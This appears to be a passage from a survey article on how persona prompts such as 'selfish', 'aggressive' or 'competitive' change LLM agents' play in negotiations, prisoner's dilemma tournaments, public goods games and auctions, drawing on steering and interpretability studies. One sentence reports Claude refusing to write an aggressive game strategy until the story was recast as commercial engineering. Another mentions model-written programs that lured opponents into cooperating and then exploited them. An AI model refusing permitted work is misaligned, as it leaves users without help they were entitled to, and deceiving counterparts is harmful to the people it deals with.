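A developer could perhaps put some of the tactics learned in training into a prompt, such as telling the untrained Qwen buyer to open at a fifth of its budget, rise in small steps and claim an early limit. The tested playbooks in Imas and colleagues' car game suggest that such detailed strategy can matter a great deal, though it would not adjust when a seller stopped responding as expected. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that their own study lacks a scripted seller to show how far a fixed strategy would get.

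Training with a reward also doesn't always make models bargain harder. Tabacof and Joglekar describe a 2026 study by Bergemann and colleagues, who trained two Qwen3 models to haggle over a single issue. Reinforcement learning restored the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, but the models captured less surplus.

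## Selfish personas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma without messages, a persona can affect the result only through the model's moves. Phelps and Russell ran an early test of this kind, prompting GPT-3.5 to be selfish, competitive, cooperative or altruistic. Their paper, *The machine psychology of cooperation* (2025), examines whether GPT models can act on such descriptions in economic games.

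Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five commercial models played 10,000 games of ten rounds each, making 200,000 decisions in total. Each model played only against a copy of itself. Each player's prompt contained one line about its character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

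### One game in ten sizes

The prompt describes a criminal interrogation with two possible moves, Option A and Option B, and includes an instruction to keep penalty points as low as possible. If both players choose B, each gets 2 points, and if both choose A, each gets 6. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets none and the other gets 10. Choosing B is therefore cooperation and choosing A is defection. Both players know that the game lasts ten rounds, but each can only guess the other's persona from the other's moves.

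Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. A lone cooperator got 0.1 penalty points per round in the smallest version and 10,000 in the largest. The scaling should make no difference to a player who only wants the lowest total, because it doesn't change which choices lead to that total.

The scale of the penalties did affect how often the models cooperated. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at the smallest scale and in 91% when the penalties were twice their original size. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, staying between 37% and 45%, but even that range was too wide to be easily explained by chance.

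The effect of the personas also depended on the size of the penalties. In the table below, "small stakes" are the two scales at which no penalty is above 1, and "larger stakes" are the other eight. A plus sign in the cooperation columns means the model cooperated *more* when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

| Selfish persona compared with cooperative persona | Cooperation, small stakes | Cooperation, larger stakes | Estimated ten-round penalty, small stakes | Estimated ten-round penalty, larger stakes |
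|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +22.2 points | −20.7 points | +7 | −7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +13.5 points | −1.8 points | +4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +45.6 points | −22.4 points | +11 | −6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | +91.1 points | +67.9 points | +28 | +21 |
| Grok 4.20 | +44.1 points | +30.3 points | +14 | +7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −57.7 points | −68.0 points | −16 | −19 |

All five main models cooperated more under the selfish persona when the stakes were small. At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini 3.5 cooperated less under the selfish persona, and the persona made no detectable difference to GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at all ten stake sizes. Averaged across those sizes, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% of the time when told to be selfish.

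The switch in Claude and Gemini 3.5 is abrupt. Gemini 3.5 cooperated 58 points more under the selfish persona when the worst penalty was 1, but 12 points less when it was 2.5.

The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the persona at every scale, and it is the only one of the six that a user could have relied on to play selfishly when told to. Han and colleagues put it in an appendix because its provider had labelled it a preview, so other researchers may not be able to test the same version. They say they based this decision on the label, not the results.

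### What each persona earned

The cooperation rates show whether a model followed its persona. The last two columns of the table use the penalties to estimate what the persona earned. They use the original scale, on which each player receives 20 penalty points for ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 60 for ten rounds of mutual defection.

The calculation starts from the price of being nice. A player who cooperates instead of defecting gets 2 more penalty points if the other player cooperates and 4 more if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability *q*, this gives:

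cost of one cooperative move = 4 − 2*q*

Qwen cooperated 43.5% of the time overall, so a cooperative move lowered its score by about 3.1 points on average. The selfish Qwen cooperated 73 percentage points more often than the cooperative one, so it scored about 2.3 points lower per round, or 23 per game.

The result also depends on the other player's persona. The next table gives rough penalties per round, averaged over all ten scales, for the model that most strongly did the opposite of what it was told and for the one that followed its instructions.

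| Player's persona / other player's persona | Qwen3 235B-A22B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish / selfish | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Selfish / cooperative | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| Cooperative / selfish | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperative / cooperative | 5.8 | 2.3 |

For someone using Gemini 3.1, choosing a persona is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The selfish persona gets a lower penalty whether the opponent is selfish or cooperative, but when both players are selfish, each gets more than twice the penalty they would get if both were cooperative. Qwen presents the same dilemma with the labels swapped. Its "cooperative" persona exploits the other player, while two "selfish" copies cooperate fairly well.

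These estimates assume that a player's moves don't affect what the other player does next. If defecting makes the other player cooperate less, it is less profitable, because the other player's cooperation is worth 6 to 8 points per round, while defecting gains only 2 to 4. At larger stakes, the selfish Claude would lose its whole advantage if the other player made about one fewer cooperative move for every two extra defections. For Gemini 3.5, one fewer for every three would be enough.

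The models reacted to each other, but not strongly. In all five main models, a player's own previous move predicted its next move better than the other player's previous move did, though for Claude the difference was modest. Qwen cooperated slightly less after the other player had cooperated. None of these models played much like tit for tat, so a selfish persona in this study faced milder retaliation than it would have from a player that strictly reciprocated.

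### Why cooperators scored no worse

Han and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a player cooperated and how well it scored (a rank correlation of −0.015), even though every cooperative move gives up points. A player's score was strongly correlated with how much the other player cooperated (+0.916).

The reason is that cooperators mostly met other cooperators. Both players in a game ran on the same model, in the same language and at the same scale, so anything that made one of them cooperative tended to do the same to the other. A simplified example shows how this can hide the cost of cooperating. Suppose that every player either always cooperates or always defects, and that five out of seven players of each kind meet their own kind:

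- A cooperator gets 20 points against another cooperator and 100 against a defector. Its average is (5 × 20 + 2 × 100) / 7, or about 43.
- A defector gets 60 points against another defector and none against a cooperator. Its average is (5 × 60 + 2 × 0) / 7, which is also about 43.

The correlation between cooperating and scoring is then exactly zero. But any of these cooperators would have saved 20 points by defecting against the same unconditional cooperator, and 40 points by defecting against the same defector.

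A user therefore can't tell from the correlation whether to choose a selfish persona. A company that changes its own agent's prompt does not change the prompts of the agents it deals with, but in self-play, a model that becomes less cooperative for some general reason also faces a less cooperative opponent.

### A crime story, penalties and fractions

Han and colleagues think the most likely cause of Qwen's and Grok's backward responses is the crime story used to present the game, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. A model that takes "You are cooperative" to mean helping the interrogator would betray its partner, which would count as defection.

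Another possible explanation, though a conjecture, is that the model misreads the penalties as *rewards*, which would swap the selfish and cooperative options. Option B would then be the selfish choice because it earns more than A whatever the other player does, with 10 rather than 6 if the other player chooses A and 2 rather than 0 if the other chooses B. Option A would be the cooperative choice because two players who both choose it get 6 each, while two who both choose B get 2 each. A model that made this mistake while following its persona would appear to do the opposite.

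The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easy, because they call the numbers penalties but tell the player to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues took the templates from an earlier project and kept the inconsistency so that their results would be comparable. However, the inconsistency can't explain all of the results. Each language supplied a fifth of the games, so if the persona had no effect in the other three languages, a complete reversal in Arabic and Chinese would raise the average effect to at most +40 points. Qwen exceeded that at every scale, and Gemini 3.5 and Grok exceeded it at small stakes, so all three must also have responded backwards in at least one of English, French and Vietnamese.

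Neither the story nor the word "penalty" changes with the scale, so neither explains on its own why Claude and Gemini 3.5 switched direction. Something about small numbers must also matter. Fractions below 1 are rarer in payoff tables than whole numbers, and models split them into different pieces of text. Han and colleagues tested one simple version of this idea in Gemini 3.5 by writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two. This changed cooperation by only about one percentage point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. So the number of decimal places is probably not the cause, but the experiment doesn't identify the actual one.

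Two gaps in the design limit what the games can show about ruthless personas. Every player had either a selfish or a cooperative persona, with no neutral player for comparison. When Claude did better with the selfish persona at larger stakes, it's therefore unclear whether the selfish persona helped or the cooperative one hurt. The models also never played a fixed opponent, such as one that always cooperates, so the games can't show whether a model with a selfish persona would recognize an easy target.

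The persona was also only three words long, and most of the models were their makers' small, cheap ones. Grok ran without its reasoning mode. A stronger model that works through the penalties before choosing might not do the opposite of what it was told. Still, the plain instruction "You are selfish" made some widely used models more generous, and a user could not have known this from the prompt alone.

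### Told to maximize, and cooperating anyway

Simply telling models to earn as much as possible also leads to surprising play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) told four open models that they were rational agents whose goal was to maximize their own total payoff. The prompt named the game as the prisoner's dilemma, used the common payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, and mentioned that both players defect in equilibrium. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself.

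When they had to answer with a single word, the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round of every run. Llama-3-8B, the smallest, defected almost every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the larger models' play a complete failure because they measure how far it is from the equilibrium. Measured by payoff, it was a success, since two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each over 50 rounds, while two who always defect earn 50 each. The prompt gave the length of the game only as "many rounds", so the players had no announced last round in which to defect safely.

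The larger models defected more and earned less when they reasoned step by step before answering. Both copies of Llama-3-70B defected in almost every round, which cut their earnings by about two thirds. The two Qwen models also defected more, though their results varied a lot from run to run.

When paired with Llama-3-8B, the larger models soon defected too, and nearly every round ended in mutual defection, as happens when an unconditional defector plays against tit for tat. At the payoffs used, Llama-3-8B would have scored somewhat under 60 points in such a game. It may have finished slightly ahead of its partner, but a steady cooperator would have scored 150 with the same partner.

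These models played well against both partners, but apparently not because they had worked out the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt one step at a time. They removed the remark about the equilibrium, then removed the name of the game, and then changed the payoff numbers, and the larger models still cooperated in at least 89% of rounds. When they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%, although the payoffs still offered the same choice.

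Llama-3-8B's cooperation depended on the wording in a different way. It cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, and in about half when the prompt gave the same payoffs without the name. The model seems to have associated the famous game's name with the idea that players are supposed to defect.

In a further test with six randomly generated dilemmas, again labelled with circles and squares, the larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. A tendency to cooperate or defect that depends on one English word could disappear as soon as a developer renames the moves.

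The names of the moves may also help explain the backward personas. A player who reads "You are cooperative" and can choose a move called "Cooperate" only has to match the words. In the game used by Han and colleagues, the moves were called Option A and Option B, so the model had to work out from the penalties which one was cooperative. Rerunning the experiment with descriptive names would show how much of the confusion came from the neutral labels.

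### Where the cooperation comes from

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which word each model would choose if it stopped at a given layer. In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" was the more likely choice for about the first three quarters of the 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% at the last layer. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it rose similarly late but ended at 82% and 59%, so "Cooperate" remained the more likely choice.

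They argue that the size of this last correction matches how the three models play when reasoning step by step, but their figures contradict this. They count Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative in that condition because its distance from the equilibrium was 0.00, but zero on their scale means constant defection. The final readings do fit the games with one-word answers, in which the small model defected and the large ones cooperated.

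Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found an even stronger surge toward "cooperate" in the version of Llama-3-8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and there the last layer didn't correct it. In that model at least, the tendency seems to come from the pre-training text, in which good people generally cooperate, rather than from developers training the model to be nice. This fits the view that a model continues a prompt in the way its training text makes likely, whatever goal the prompt sets.

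### Words and choices under steering

Besides prompting a model, researchers can change its character by altering its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while it writes. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas twice, once after instructions to be altruistic and once after instructions to be self-interested. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for altruism. Adding this direction to the activations during a game should make the model more altruistic, and subtracting it should make the model more selfish.

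They recorded the models' choices separately from the impression their answers made. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100 and extracted the decision, such as the number of dollars given away. The rater could see the decision too, so the separation isn't perfect, and counts of particular words are a cleaner measure of how the answers sounded.

Adding altruism changed both the model's choices and its explanations. In the dictator game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the unaltered model gave away $15 on average. With a strong push towards altruism, it gave $55, and words like "kind" became common in its explanations.

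Subtracting altruism mostly changed how the model talked. At a moderate strength the model became slightly more selfish, but at a higher strength it offered more money in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. A larger offer may be prudent in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse it, but in the dictator game it only loses money. Yet at this higher strength, the model's dictator game answers used the word "utility" 1.5 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for the unaltered model. This is an unusually clear case of performed maximization, because the other player in that game cannot punish a selfish choice.

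The model's words and choices also diverged when it was steered to be kinder. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, the strongest steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. Sun and Zhang built a second direction, for forgiveness, and tested it in a game where the model could invest money with a partner who had cheated it before. As they added more of this direction, the rater found the answers more forgiving, but the model invested less money. It sent only about $30, even as it wrote warmly about rebuilding trust.

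Strong pushes in either direction also made the answers less coherent, so some of the odd choices may come from damage to the model. The method may also explain the failure to produce real selfishness, because the opposite of altruism inside the model need not be selfishness. Sun and Zhang raise this possibility, having found that prompts urging self-interest produced ratings much like those with no such prompt. The model's default gift of $15 suggests a simpler explanation, that it had little generosity to remove.

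### What separates a selfish choice from a generous one

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer result from a more generous model. Without a persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% of the money in the dictator game. Calling it "a generous decision maker" raised this only to 49.1%, but calling it "a selfish decision maker" lowered it to 22.1%. With the selfish persona, the model kept 77.9% of the money, about 45% more than the 53.6% it kept without a persona.

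Here a single word got the model to maximize its earnings effectively, but in the easiest possible setting. The other player can neither refuse nor retaliate, and the model keeps every dollar it doesn't give away. Even so, the selfish model gave away more than a fifth of the money and got nothing in return, which a player that cared only about its payoff would not do.

To find out what the word changed inside the model, Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. From more than eight million features, they picked the 2,048 that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. Some were linked to strategy, with words such as "zero" and "minimal" on the selfish side and "split" and "equal" on the fair side. Others were linked to feelings, about nine tenths of them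 negative, with words such as "hate" and "sad".

They then copied the values of chosen features from one condition into the other without changing the prompt. Copying the strategy features considerably changed how much money the model kept, but copying the feeling features had little effect. The bad feelings that came with the selfish persona therefore contributed little to the money it kept in this model. Features mostly active in multi-step reasoning tasks also had a larger effect than those mostly active in quick judgements. Giving a generous model the selfish values of the reasoning features cut its gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the quick-judgement features.

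Zhang and colleagues also combined these features into a single direction and added or subtracted it in other games, with no persona in the prompt. Adding and subtracting it both worked, unlike with the altruism direction in Qwen 2.5-7B. In the ultimatum game, pushing the model towards selfishness lowered both its offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A player who cares only about money should accept smaller offers. The tough bargainers in price negotiations instead refused profitable deals, which suggests that a harsh persona often adds pride to self-interest.

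In the trust game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, the same push cut the average investment from 16.4% of the player's money to 2.8%. Whether investing less earns the player more depends on how much the partner would have returned.

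## Aggressive strategies written by models for prisoner's dilemma tournaments

The models in the last section chose their moves round by round, and several did the opposite of what their persona called for. A model can also write its whole strategy before the game starts, as a program that then plays for it. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat won, and the other top programs also never defected first. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the lesson as being nice and retaliating. Which program wins depends on which others enter. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a much larger tournament with more than 250 programs, reports that tit for tat did not win it.

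### From an attitude to a program

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral tournament strategies in plain English, 25 of each for every style of prompt. The default prompt described the game in technical terms. The "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its first draft. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapted its plan to the real game.

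ChatGPT-4o turned every plan into Python code, which the researchers checked by hand. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0. In some matches, every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

The aggressive plans usually opened by defecting. Those written by Claude often compared the two players' running scores, and some plans switched to cooperating after both players had defected several times in a row. Here is an invented example: "Defect, and keep defecting. If both players have defected three times in a row, cooperate twice. If the other player cooperates too, cooperate for ten rounds, then defect again."

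The plan's code takes the list of past moves and returns the next one. Against tit for tat, it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the next three. It earns nothing in the fifth, when it cooperates while tit for tat is still retaliating, and then 3 in each of the ten rounds of mutual cooperation that follow. Both players therefore earn 38 points in 15 rounds. Over the whole match each scores 2,531, whereas steady cooperation would have earned each 3,000.

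The models followed the persona. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive plans cooperated in 26% of rounds against cooperative plans, which cooperated with one another almost all the time. The neutral plans behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones, so a model that is not asked to be aggressive or cooperative already writes something close to tit for tat. Claude often refused to write an aggressive plan for a story about academics who could hide their findings from a colleague. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering.

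### Beating the opponent and earning less

To see whether aggression pays, compare an aggressive plan with a cooperative one that faces the same kind of opponent. These are the average points per round without flipped moves:

| Model and prompt | Aggressive plan vs aggressive | Cooperative plan vs aggressive | Aggressive plan vs cooperative | Cooperative plan vs cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
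| ChatGPT-4o, default | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 1.87 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 1.64 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.64 |

Aggression lowered a plan's score by 0.4 to 1.6 points per round against cooperative plans. It raised the score only against other aggressive plans, and only with the default prompt.

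With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive plans averaged 2.09 points per round against cooperative plans, which averaged 1.55. The aggressive plans would look successful by win rate, but they scored 30% less than the 3.00 points a cooperative plan would have earned in the same position. They also didn't exploit their opponents very often. Each unanswered defection opens a gap of 5 points, so a gap of 0.54 points per round means that the aggressive plans made about one more unanswered defection than their opponents in every nine rounds.

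### Copying the successful

Willis and colleagues also simulated how the attitudes would spread through a population. Each of the twelve starting players had one attitude and drew a new strategy of that type for every match. After all the players had played each other, the simulation picked one to copy, with higher scorers more likely to be picked, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen player. This was repeated until all twelve had the same attitude. If attitude didn't affect scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

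The payoffs above imply only weak selection against aggression. In a population with four players of each kind, a ChatGPT-4o aggressor (default prompt) earns 22.8 points per round in total from its eleven opponents, while a cooperative or neutral player earns about 27.1. The next player copied is therefore aggressive about 30% of the time, rather than the third expected if all players earned the same. That small disadvantage adds up, and aggression took over in only 14% of runs.

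When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, all three attitudes earned about 21.4 points, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. Cooperative players need to meet enough other cooperative players for their higher earnings together to make up for their losses to aggressors.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 500 populations per condition instead of 100. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the share of runs that ended with an entirely aggressive population, from the combination of model and prompt with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

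| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | 2025 study (6 combinations) | Newer US models (12) | Chinese models (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Balanced, flipped moves | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Aggressive majority, flipped moves | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

In balanced populations without flipped moves, cooperation was the most frequent end state in ten of the twelve combinations with the newer US models. Neutral plans led in the other two, and aggressive plans led in none.

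The count of ten could easily change because cooperative and neutral plans play so much alike. Four runs out of 500 decided one of the two neutral results. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model recode about a tenth of the Chinese models' plans, the lead switched between cooperative and neutral in five of the twelve combinations. The finding that aggression does poorly is much more reliable, because aggression was the rarest end state in all 30 combinations across the three studies.

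The newer models also differed in how literally they took the word "aggressive". This table shows how their aggressive plans did against cooperative ones with the default prompt:

| Model | Rounds in which the aggressive plan cooperated | Its points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 1.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 1.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29% | 1.88 |
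| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 2.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 2.40 |

Cooperative plans earned about 3.00 in the same position, whichever model wrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the aggressive plans that came closest to that score, and those plans cooperated most of the time. Qwen3-Max followed the persona exactly, and its plans earned what two players get when both always defect.

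### When moves go wrong

Aggression did much better when moves could accidentally flip, partly because accidents disrupt cooperation. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points per round.

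The measured payoffs fit this. With the default prompt, cooperative pairs fell from 3.00 to 2.62 points for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Aggressive plans that faced cooperative ones hardly changed, from 2.09 to 2.17 for ChatGPT-4o and from 1.42 to 1.45 for Claude. So the gap narrowed mainly because the cooperative pairs scored less. Willis and colleagues add that accidents help disguise aggression, since a defection may no longer be deliberate.

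In the 2025 study, an aggressive plan never earned more than a cooperative one against the same kind of opponent when noise could flip moves. Aggressive plans took over slightly more often than either rival in one noisy condition (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the refine prompt, 37% of runs), but with only 100 runs, chance could easily explain the difference.

The newer models produced clearer exceptions. In balanced populations with flipped moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive prose plans took over in 40% of runs. Among the Chinese models, aggressive strategies led in six of twelve combinations, including all three from DeepSeek. In populations with an aggressive majority and flipped moves, aggressive strategies finished clearly above their starting share for Gemini 2.5 Flash with two of the three prompts (77% and 73%) and for GLM-5.1 with the prose prompt (80%).

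Qwen3-Max changed the most. With the default prompt, its aggressive strategies took over in 1% of balanced populations without flipped moves and 44% with them. The models wrote separate plans for the games with flipped moves, so some of that increase may come from the different plans rather than the flipped moves. It's hard to know because Zúñiga Bolívar's payoff tables cover only the games without flipped moves.

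An aggressive strategy can take over a population without earning more, though, because selection rewards a player for outscoring its neighbours, and an aggressor can do that by lowering their scores. Without flipped moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive prose plans earned 1.29 points per round against one another, while its cooperative ones earned 2.57. If every user chose the aggressive persona, they would each earn about half as much as if everyone chose the cooperative one.

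### Poor exploiters or wary opponents

The players exchange no messages, and a fixed program makes every move, so a persona can affect the score only through the plan. The model cannot start overplaying its persona partway through a match. Friendly agents in the MIT competition may have succeeded partly because of their manners, but tone cannot influence an opponent in these tournaments.

The remaining explanations for the low scores are that the models write poor exploitative strategies or that even good ones gain little against opponents that retaliate.

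A strategy can gain very little by exploiting tit for tat. Tit for tat answers every defection in the next round, so the two players' totals never differ by more than 5 points. Together, the players can earn at most 6 points per round. Over 1,000 rounds, the highest possible score against tit for tat is therefore 3,002, only 2 points more than a player who always cooperates would get. A player reaches that score by defecting only in the last round.

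Results from other programs are similar. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) examined which strategies spread well when they start out rare in a population, including some trained to do so. The strong ones generally did not defect first but did retaliate. Strategies evolved only to maximize their own total score could also do well, and they reached mutual cooperation with many opponents.

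This limit explains why aggression couldn't win, but not why GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive plans earned 1.08 when 3.00 was available. A plan can test its opponent with a single early defection, as the adaptive player in the first section does, and give up only one point over a whole match against tit for tat. Many of the models' aggressive plans gave up far more than that against cooperative plans, so they were also bad at exploiting opponents.

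Aggressive strategies improved when the models revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive plans earned 1.89 points against cooperative ones with the default prompt and 2.82 with the refine prompt. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues attributed a similar improvement in ChatGPT-4o's plans to more cooperation, so revision seems to have worked more by making the plans less ruthless than by making them cunning. Models can produce cunning plans when they get feedback, however. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, models that rewrote their programs after seeing tournament results found robust cooperative plans, but also deceptive ones that lured the opponent into cooperating and then took advantage.

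### A test with easier victims

Opponents that can be exploited would help separate the two explanations, as long as some of them take skill to exploit. A player who always cooperates doesn't, because any strategy that always defects scores the maximum against it. Tit for two tats is a better test. It retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a skilled exploiter would alternate between defecting and cooperating and never trigger retaliation.

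| Total over 1,000 rounds | vs always cooperates | vs tit for two tats | vs tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Always defect | 5,000 | 1,008 | 1,004 |
| The invented aggressive plan | 5,000 | 2,685 | 2,531 |
| Best possible score | 5,000 | 4,002 | 3,002 |

If a model's aggressive plans scored near 4,000 against tit for two tats, that would show they were good at exploiting opponents but had been matched against ones they couldn't exploit. A score near 1,000 would mean that the plans, despite their length, amounted to always defecting.

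The table also shows how much a persona's success depends on its opponents. The invented plan scores 469 points less than steady cooperation would against tit for tat, but 2,000 more against a pushover. In a field of only those two opponents, it does better than steady cooperation once about one in five is a pushover.

Willis and colleagues ran one tournament that comes close to this test. Strategies written with each of the three attitudes played against eleven well-known programs written by people, one of which chooses its moves at random. A random player can't retaliate, so always defecting against it earns an average of 3 points a round, while always cooperating earns only 1.5. The aggressive strategies still did poorly overall with the default prompt, though ChatGPT-4o's refined ones did much better. The published scores are averages over all opponents, so they don't show how each attitude's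 strategies did against the random player.

Aggressive plans can also exploit cooperative plans written by the same model. GLM-5.1's cooperative prose plans earned only 1.17 points per round against its aggressive ones, which earned 2.12. With eight aggressors among twelve players and no flipped moves, an aggressor totals 19.2 points per round and a cooperator 18.3. Aggression took over most often in this combination.

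### Groups in which nobody can single out a defector

Retaliation is harder when there are many anonymous players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small models write "selfish" and "collective" plans for such games. In each round of their public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players, so each player gets 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Players see only how many others contributed, not who.

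One plan that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote under the selfish persona keeps its point in the first and last rounds. In between, it contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row, with no decline. After two bad rounds in a row, it stops for good. If every player uses this plan, nobody ever contributes, because each is waiting for the others to start.

The study then let simulated users copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish plans across three games. In the public goods game, the population finished only 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote most of the surviving selfish plans in two of the three games, although its aggressive plans had taken over at most 12% of balanced prisoner's dilemma populations without flipped moves.

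This suggests that the threat of retaliation limited its aggressive plans in the two-player game more than a lack of skill did. The comparison isn't clean, because the prompts and the copying rules differ, and players also lose more by contributing in a large group. A player who contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64.

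## Competitive bidders in auctions

In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, aggressive plans did badly largely because their opponents retaliated. A bidder in an auction can lose money without any retaliation, by winning at too high a price. A bidder with a "competitive" persona can therefore win more auctions and still lose money.

### How much to bid

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays that bid. Winning with a bid equal to what the object is worth to you brings no profit, so you have to bid less, which economists call shading. A lower bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI agents that bid for steps of a shared task.

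Suppose there are *n* bidders, and each has a private value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the others all bid the same fraction of their values, the chance that a bid of *b* beats all of them is proportional to *b* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. A bidder with value *v* then has an expected profit proportional to:

(*v* − *b*) × *b*^(*n* − 1)

A bidder's expected profit is highest when (*n* − 1)(*v* − *b*) = *b*, which gives *b* = (*n* − 1)/*n* × *v*. If everyone bids that fraction of their own value, the bids are in equilibrium.

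With three bidders, each bidder does best by bidding two thirds of their value. The table shows what different bids earn a bidder with a value of 60, when values run from 0 to 100 and both rivals bid optimally.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from a win | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 30 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 36% | 20 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 56% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 55 | 68% | 5 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 81% | 0 | 0 |
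| 70 | 100% | −10 | −10 |

A combative bid of 55 wins almost twice as often as the optimal bid of 40 but earns less than half as much. A bidder who always bid the same fraction of their value, eleven twelfths, would win about 52% of auctions instead of a third, but would earn an average of 3.1 instead of 8.3.

More aggressive rivals don't justify a higher bid here. If both rivals bid their full values, 40 is still the best bid for someone with a value of 60. It now earns only 3.2 on average, but a bid of 55 would earn 1.5.

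The word "competitive" can also lead a buyer to offer either less or more, depending on the game. A competitive buyer in Jeon and colleagues' haggling game tried to pay less, but a competitive bidder in an auction will naturally try to outbid the others, which means paying more. Sellers competing for customers can make the equivalent mistake by cutting their prices too far. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) lists bidding at cost, which leaves no profit, among models' failures in such a market.

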